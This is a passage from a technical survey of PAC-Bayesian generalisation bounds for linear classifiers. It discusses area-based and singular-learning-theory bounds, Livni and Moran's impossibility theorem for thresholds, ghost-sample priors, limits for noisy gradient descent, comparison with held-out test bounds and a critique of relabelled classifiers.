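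For m = 1000, τ = √m ≈ 32 and δ = 0.05, the added terms come to 0.005, which has the same effect as increasing the divergence by 5. But a τ this small may give a poor centre. With d_e = 10, for example, the training risk of such a draw can exceed the lowest possible value by 0.32 on average. The method also requires an exact sample, although Dziugaite and Roy prove that sampling from a distribution close enough to the target is enough.

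### Two analyses from 2026

Maurer and colleagues addressed the problem of random labels by keeping the data in the bound. They studied the interpolation regime, in which a class is rich enough to fit even random labels. Earlier bounds for the Gibbs posterior, of order λ/m or √(λ/m), are vacuous there once λ exceeds m. Instead of a limit on the divergence, they use the area under the training-risk curve. If a classifier h drawn from Q_λ makes no training errors, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

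R(h) ≤ 2( A + ln(2√m/δ) )/m,

where A is the area from 0 to λ. Real and random labels may both give a training risk of zero at large λ, but with real labels the training risk usually falls much sooner as λ rises, which makes A smaller.

For linear classifiers, A approaches ln(1/p) as λ grows, where p is the prior probability of the weight vectors that make no training errors. For the arc with prior probability 0.01, the bound is 0.024 with 1000 examples and δ = 0.05. Now suppose that all 1000 feature vectors are orthogonal, which requires at least 1000 features. Under the prior N(0, I), the predicted labels are then independent coin tosses, so p = 2^−1000 for any set of labels, and A is 693. The bound is 1.4, which is vacuous, and Catoni's bound approaches 0.501. A linear classifier can fit such data perfectly, but the fit is no evidence that it will predict new labels better than chance.

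Maurer and colleagues also computed close upper bounds on the test error of neural networks trained with Langevin methods on three image datasets. These bounds are estimates rather than guarantees, because they had to calibrate the areas with a second run on random labels, for which the true error is known to be 1/2.

Wang and Yang (2026), in *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory*, bound the excess risk using the real log canonical threshold, a quantity from algebraic geometry that replaces the number of parameters when many parameter values give the same predictions. Roughly, the threshold is λ if the prior probability of an excess risk below t shrinks like t^λ as t goes to zero. If the risk has a single minimum and grows quadratically in all d directions around it, the parameters with excess risk below t form an ellipsoid of volume proportional to t^(d/2),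 so the threshold is d/2. Directions in which the risk is constant add nothing to the threshold.

Under conditions on the loss that allow fast rates, their bounds on the excess risk are of order (threshold × ln m)/m. These bounds include the ln m factor that localisation removes, but they hold for finite samples, unlike most results in singular learning theory. The main applications are matrix completion and neural networks, where the threshold can be far below d/2.

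Linear models gain less. With a logistic loss and linearly independent features, the threshold is d/2, which gives the usual result. If the d features span only r dimensions, for example because some are copies of others, the threshold falls to r/2. With the 0–1 loss, the length of w never affects the risk. In the example with label noise and uniform directions, however, the excess risk grows in proportion to the angle from w* instead of its square, and the same calculation of prior probability gives an exponent of d − 1.

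## Where the bounds fail for linear classifiers

Some linear classifiers are easy to learn, but no PAC-Bayesian bound with a prior fixed in advance can guarantee this for every data distribution. An example needs only one feature. Let x be a whole number, and let the threshold classifier h_k output −1 if x ≤ k and +1 if x > k. This is a linear classifier on the features x and 1 because its output is the sign of x − k − 1/2.

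### An easy problem without a useful bound

A distribution is realisable if some threshold labels every input correctly. Suppose it is, and the learner picks any threshold that makes no training errors. Its true risk can exceed ε only if none of the m examples falls in a region of probability ε just below the true threshold, or none falls in a similar region just above it. This has probability at most 2(1 − ε)^m, so about ln(2/δ)/ε examples are enough to keep the true risk within ε with probability at least 1 − δ, however many values x can take. With 1000 examples, the true risk is below 0.4 per cent with probability at least 95 per cent.

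Livni and Moran (2020), in *A Limitation of the PAC-Bayes Framework*, proved that PAC-Bayesian bounds cannot reproduce this guarantee. Take any algorithm that turns m examples into a posterior Q, and any number N, however large. Then there is a realisable distribution such that, for every prior P, with probability at least 1/16 over the draw of the training set,

KL(Q‖P) > N or R(Q) > 1/4.

The bounds fail even when the prior depends on the distribution of the data, so Catoni's ideal prior, the average of the posterior over all training sets, does not help.

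Suppose the algorithm keeps R(Q) at or below 1/4 on 99 per cent of training sets, which Livni and Moran note can be done with fewer than 50 examples. Then KL(Q‖P) exceeds N on at least 1/16 − 1/100 of training sets, or about 5 per cent, and any bound that includes it is useless there. The theorem does not cover the other training sets.

The nearest-neighbour rule, which gives each input the label of the closest training example, learns thresholds quickly. On a line, it places the threshold halfway between the last −1 and the first +1, which also gives the largest margin. No algorithm with a useful PAC-Bayesian bound on every realisable distribution can match the nearest-neighbour rule's guarantee.

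### Why no prior works

The simplest case is an algorithm that outputs a single threshold, which is equally likely to be at any of n places. The prior probabilities of these n thresholds add up to at most 1, so the average of ln(1/P(h)) is at least ln n, whatever the prior. For a million places this is 13.8. The proof also has to cover every algorithm that could lower the divergence by spreading Q over many thresholds, or over classifiers that are not thresholds.

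The proof starts with Ramsey theory, the study of regular patterns that appear in any sufficiently large structure. An algorithm might treat some inputs specially, for example by favouring round numbers. Livni and Moran show that a large enough range of inputs always contains a large subset on which the algorithm responds almost only to the order and labels of the training points. On this subset, it treats the points 1, 5 and 8 with labels −1, +1 and +1 nearly the same as 10, 70 and 100 with those labels. The probability that it predicts +1 on a new input then depends only on how many training points lie below that input. Noga Alon and colleagues had used a similar argument to show that differentially private algorithms cannot learn thresholds over an infinite range.

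The hard distribution is uniform over this subset, with the true threshold in the middle. The m training points divide the subset into m + 1 gaps, and the probability of predicting +1 is nearly constant within each gap. If the algorithm has learned anything, this probability is low well below the true threshold and high well above it, so it must jump by order 1/m at one of the training points.

Now move that training point between its two neighbours and leave the others where they are. The order does not change, so the jump moves with the point. With enough independent draws from Q, an observer could work out where the jump is. Draws from a fixed prior P cannot indicate many different places with high probability, because the probabilities of these outcomes add up to at most 1. P is therefore far from Q for most positions of the point. If the point has K possible positions, the divergence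 is typically at least of order

ln K / (m² ln ln K).

K grows with the range of inputs, so the divergence eventually exceeds any N.

### How far the theorem reaches

The hard distribution depends on the algorithm, and no single distribution is hard for all algorithms. If the learner knows the input distribution, it can choose about 1/ε thresholds that divide the distribution into slices of small probability, and use a uniform prior over them. With 1000 thresholds, the divergence is at most 6.9. The theorem already allows the prior to depend on the distribution, so the algorithm must use this knowledge as well as the prior.

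Unlabelled data can take the place of this knowledge. Suppose the learner has 10,000 unlabelled inputs and 1000 labelled examples. It places a threshold at each unlabelled input and gives all the thresholds equal prior probability. Usually some of them make no training errors. A posterior on those thresholds has divergence at most ln 10,000, or 9.2, from the prior, and the kl bound with δ = 0.05 is 0.016. The theorem does not rule out priors that depend on extra data, as this one does, or priors fitted on part of the training set.

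The hard distributions also need an enormous range of inputs. For inputs from 1 to n and m examples, the theorem's lower limit on the divergence involves taking the logarithm of n at least m times. For 64-bit numbers, n is 2^64, and taking the base-2 logarithm five times gives a number below 1, so the theorem gives no information about 64-bit inputs with five or more examples. A uniform prior over all 2^64 thresholds has a divergence of 44.4. With 1000 examples and no training errors, the kl bound is then 0.050, which is much weaker than 0.4 per cent but still useful.

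Livni and Moran show that the number of examples a PAC-Bayesian guarantee needs grows at least like log* n, the number of times the logarithm must be applied to n to bring it down to 1 or less. They call this mild dependence on n perhaps the biggest caveat of their result, and they leave open whether that many examples would be enough.

The theorem is consistent with margin bounds because margins can shrink as n grows. Let the features be x and the constant n, and let the true threshold be in the middle of the range. The two inputs closest to the threshold have a normalised margin of about 0.4/n. Suppose only these two inputs occur. One example of each is enough to learn the labels, but the divergence depends heavily on the prior and posterior. The table gives the divergence at which the Gibbs classifier's training risk is at most about 0.1 per cent.

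| Prior and posterior | n = 1000 | n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussians with identity covariance | 28 million | 28 trillion |
| Gaussians, posterior variance adjusted | 17.2 | 31.0 |
| Uniform prior over thresholds, one chosen | 6.9 | 13.8 |

The first row corresponds to a margin bound, which needs a number of examples proportional to n². The other two rows grow only like ln n. The theorem implies that no choice of prior and algorithm can stop the growth completely. However, for a uniform distribution over the n inputs, most examples lie far from the threshold, and a margin bound that allows some margin errors works well for any n.

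### Priors that depend on a second sample

*PAC-Bayes, MAC-Bayes and Conditional Mutual Information* (Grünwald, Steinke and Zakynthinou, 2021) avoids the problem by letting the prior depend on the training inputs in a restricted way. The analysis uses a second sample S′ of m examples from the same distribution, called a ghost sample because the learner never needs to collect it. It pairs each training example with the ghost example in the same position. The prior may depend on all m pairs, but not on which member of each pair belongs to the training set. Jean-Yves Audibert and Catoni had used such priors in the 2000s.

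The proof of the general theorem still works with small changes. Once we know the pairs, a separate fair coin toss decides which member of each pair is the training example. For any fixed h, the difference between its errors on S′ and on S is therefore a sum of m independent terms with mean zero, each between −1 and 1. This limits the exponential average for every prior of this kind. With λ fixed in advance, the change of measure and Markov's inequality then give, with probability at least 1 − δ,

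R(Q) ≤ R_S(Q) + λ/(2m) + ( E_S′[KL(Q‖P)] + ln(1/δ) )/λ,

where E_S′ is an average over ghost samples.

For thresholds, suppose the algorithm puts its threshold at the largest training input labelled −1, or below all the inputs if none has that label. Let the prior be uniform over 2m + 1 thresholds, one at each of the 2m inputs in the pairs and one below them all. The algorithm always chooses one of these, so the divergence is ln(2m + 1), or 7.6 for m = 1000, whatever the range of x. With δ = 0.05 and the best λ, the true risk is at most 0.146. This bound applies to a single fixed threshold, so it needs no derandomisation.

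More generally, Grünwald and colleagues show that for any class with VC dimension d, some algorithm that minimises training risk has a divergence of at most d ln(2m). This recovers the classical VC bounds. For linear classifiers with 100 features and 1000 examples, the limit is 760, so the bound again depends on the number of features. If an algorithm's output depends on only k of the training examples, the limit is k ln(2m).

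In their main theorem, the bound's divergence term shrinks like 1/m instead of 1/√m when some classifier in the class makes no errors, or when label noise is independent of the input. However, the constants are large. For the thresholds above at m = 1000, the theorem's bound on the average true risk is 0.55, while the average version of the simple bound is 0.12. The theorem's bound is smaller than the simple one only above about 27,000 examples. Its high-probability version adds a term that exceeds 1 at δ = 0.05 unless there are more than about 270,000 examples.

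### Gradient descent with added noise

Conditional bounds also have limits. In *Limitations of Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Gradient Descent Methods*, Haghifam, Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues (2022) studied gradient descent on convex losses with limited slope, over weight vectors of limited length. With suitable settings, gradient descent comes within order 1/√m of the lowest possible true loss, regardless of the number of weights. But it outputs a single weight vector, which has infinite divergence from any continuous prior. The usual remedy is to add Gaussian noise to the final weights, bound the loss of the noisy weights, and then add the changes the noise makes to the true and training losses.

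Haghifam and colleagues constructed a problem where this fails at every noise level. Each example contains one fair coin toss, 0 or 1, for each of about 1.5m² × 2^m weights. About 1.5m² of these weights have a 0 in every training example. Gradient descent moves these weights by a distinctive amount and leaves the others closer to zero, so its output almost identifies the training set. Noise strong enough to hide this pattern affects exponentially many weights and changes the loss by a constant amount. Weaker noise leaves the pattern visible, and the divergence is then at least of order m.

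The bound on the gap between true and training loss therefore stays above a constant as m grows, with a probability that does not depend on m, although the actual gap shrinks like 1/√m. This holds both for the ordinary bound with the average posterior as its prior and for the conditional bound, even if the learner chooses the noise level with full knowledge of the distribution. Haghifam and colleagues leave open whether other priors would do better, and suggest studying the Gibbs posterior as an alternative to Gaussian noise.

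Linear classifiers avoid this particular failure. As shown earlier, noise of variance σ² in every weight changes the score w·x by only about σ‖x‖, however many features there are. If the loss is bounded and has limited slope, the noise adds a term of order σ to the bound, and the divergence adds one of order ‖w‖/(σ√m). With σ of order m^(−1/4), both terms shrink like m^(−1/4), so the bound goes to zero, though more slowly than 1/√m. For smooth losses, the derandomisation method of Lemire Paquin and colleagues restores the 1/√m rate, because it depends only on the difference between the noise's effects on the two losses, not their sum.

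### Comparison with held-out data

A learner who only wants a guarantee can use a test set instead. If a fixed classifier makes k errors on the held-out examples, the binomial bound is the largest error rate at which k or fewer errors would still have probability at least δ. This bound applies directly to h_w, and Langford calls it essentially perfectly tight because it fails on almost exactly a fraction δ of test sets when the classifier's true risk is large enough.

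In the earlier case of 1000 examples with margins of 0.2, the kl bound was 0.103 for the Gibbs classifier, and doubling it gave 0.206 for h_w. If the learner instead trains on 700 of those examples and h_w makes no errors on the other 300, the binomial bound on the true risk of h_w is 0.010.

Langford compared the PAC-Bayesian bound with the binomial bound on SVMs with Gaussian kernels, using eight datasets of 145 to 1,428 examples. He held out 30 per cent of each dataset for the binomial bound. The PAC-Bayesian bound was informative but not competitive, even when he used the whole dataset for training.

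If neither method finds any errors, we can work out roughly when the PAC-Bayesian bound is smaller. Let the learner hold out a fraction f of the data. The binomial bound is about ln(1/δ)/(fm), so the kl bound on the Gibbs risk is smaller if

KL(Q‖P) < ln(1/δ)/f − ln(ξ(m)/δ).

For m = 1000 and δ = 0.05, a training-set bound beats a held-out bound only if the divergence is below 3.3 when the learner holds out 30 per cent of the data, or below 23 when it holds out 10 per cent. The margin example had a divergence of 72. Training-set bounds therefore do best when a few simple classifiers fit well and the learner can spare little data for testing. Langford found this with decision trees on the smaller datasets, where a version of the countable bound that used all the data sometimes beat the binomial bound with 20 per cent held out.

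The binomial bound gave better guarantees than PAC-Bayesian bounds on Foong and colleagues' one-feature tasks with 30 to 60 examples, even though very small samples should favour PAC-Bayesian bounds because holding out examples then harms the classifier most. The PAC-Bayesian bounds were competitive with the Chernoff bound, a common approximation to the binomial bound.

Part of the difference remains even when the learner ignores the data. Suppose Q = P, so the divergence is zero, and P is concentrated on one classifier that makes 3 errors on 30 examples. With δ = 0.05, the binomial bound is 0.239, the Chernoff bound is 0.282 and the kl bound is 0.350. Foong and colleagues showed that no choice of D(q, p) in the general theorem reproduces the binomial bound here, so matching it would require a new proof technique.

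Langford points out that a combined bound can use both training and test errors. He also suggests that a PAC-Bayesian bound may be good enough for choosing an SVM's constant C even when the bound is too loose to report.

### Relabelled classifiers

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, September 2026) criticizes the use of these bounds to explain why learning works. It points out that the KL divergence does not change if we transform the prior and the posterior in the same invertible way. For example, we can multiply every linear classifier h_w(x) by any fixed function f(x) that assigns +1 or −1 to each input. Even if f is a meaningless pattern, the distributions over w and their divergence stay the same, so the Hoeffding version of Catoni's bound allows the same gap between true and training risk for the scrambled classifiers as for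 the linear ones. Bounds based on the VC dimension also allow the same gap for both.

Ebtekar and colleagues give an example in arithmetic modulo 19 with three observations, in which the inputs 4, 8 and 11 give the outputs 4, 8 and 11. Both x and x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9 fit these observations, but at input 0 the first gives 0 and the second gives 9. Each function belongs to a class of 361 similar functions, so a bound based on class size is the same for both. They conclude that learning theory gives a reason to choose a small class but no way to decide which one. They propose a prior that favours short programs, given all the information the learner already has. This prior is an ideal that no computer can implement exactly.

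The observation about the divergence holds for the gap between training risk and true risk, but not for the true risk itself. If a linear classifier labels the data well and f is a random pattern, the scrambled classifiers have training risks near one half, and the bound on their true risk is at least that high. A Gibbs posterior computed from the same data would also be different. It would stay close to the prior, because no scrambled classifier with high prior weight fits much better than the others. Even the gap can differ, since the kl bound allows a smaller gap when the training risk is low.

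A PAC-Bayesian bound therefore distinguishes between the two classes only once the learner has data, and it gives no reason to expect in advance that linear classifiers will fit. The bound is still a valid guarantee for any prior, but anyone who cites a small divergence as the reason a method generalises must also explain why the data suit that prior. Livni and Moran's theorem further shows that any algorithm that learns thresholds on every realisable distribution must, on some of them, produce posteriors far from every prior, so closeness to a prior cannot explain its success there.
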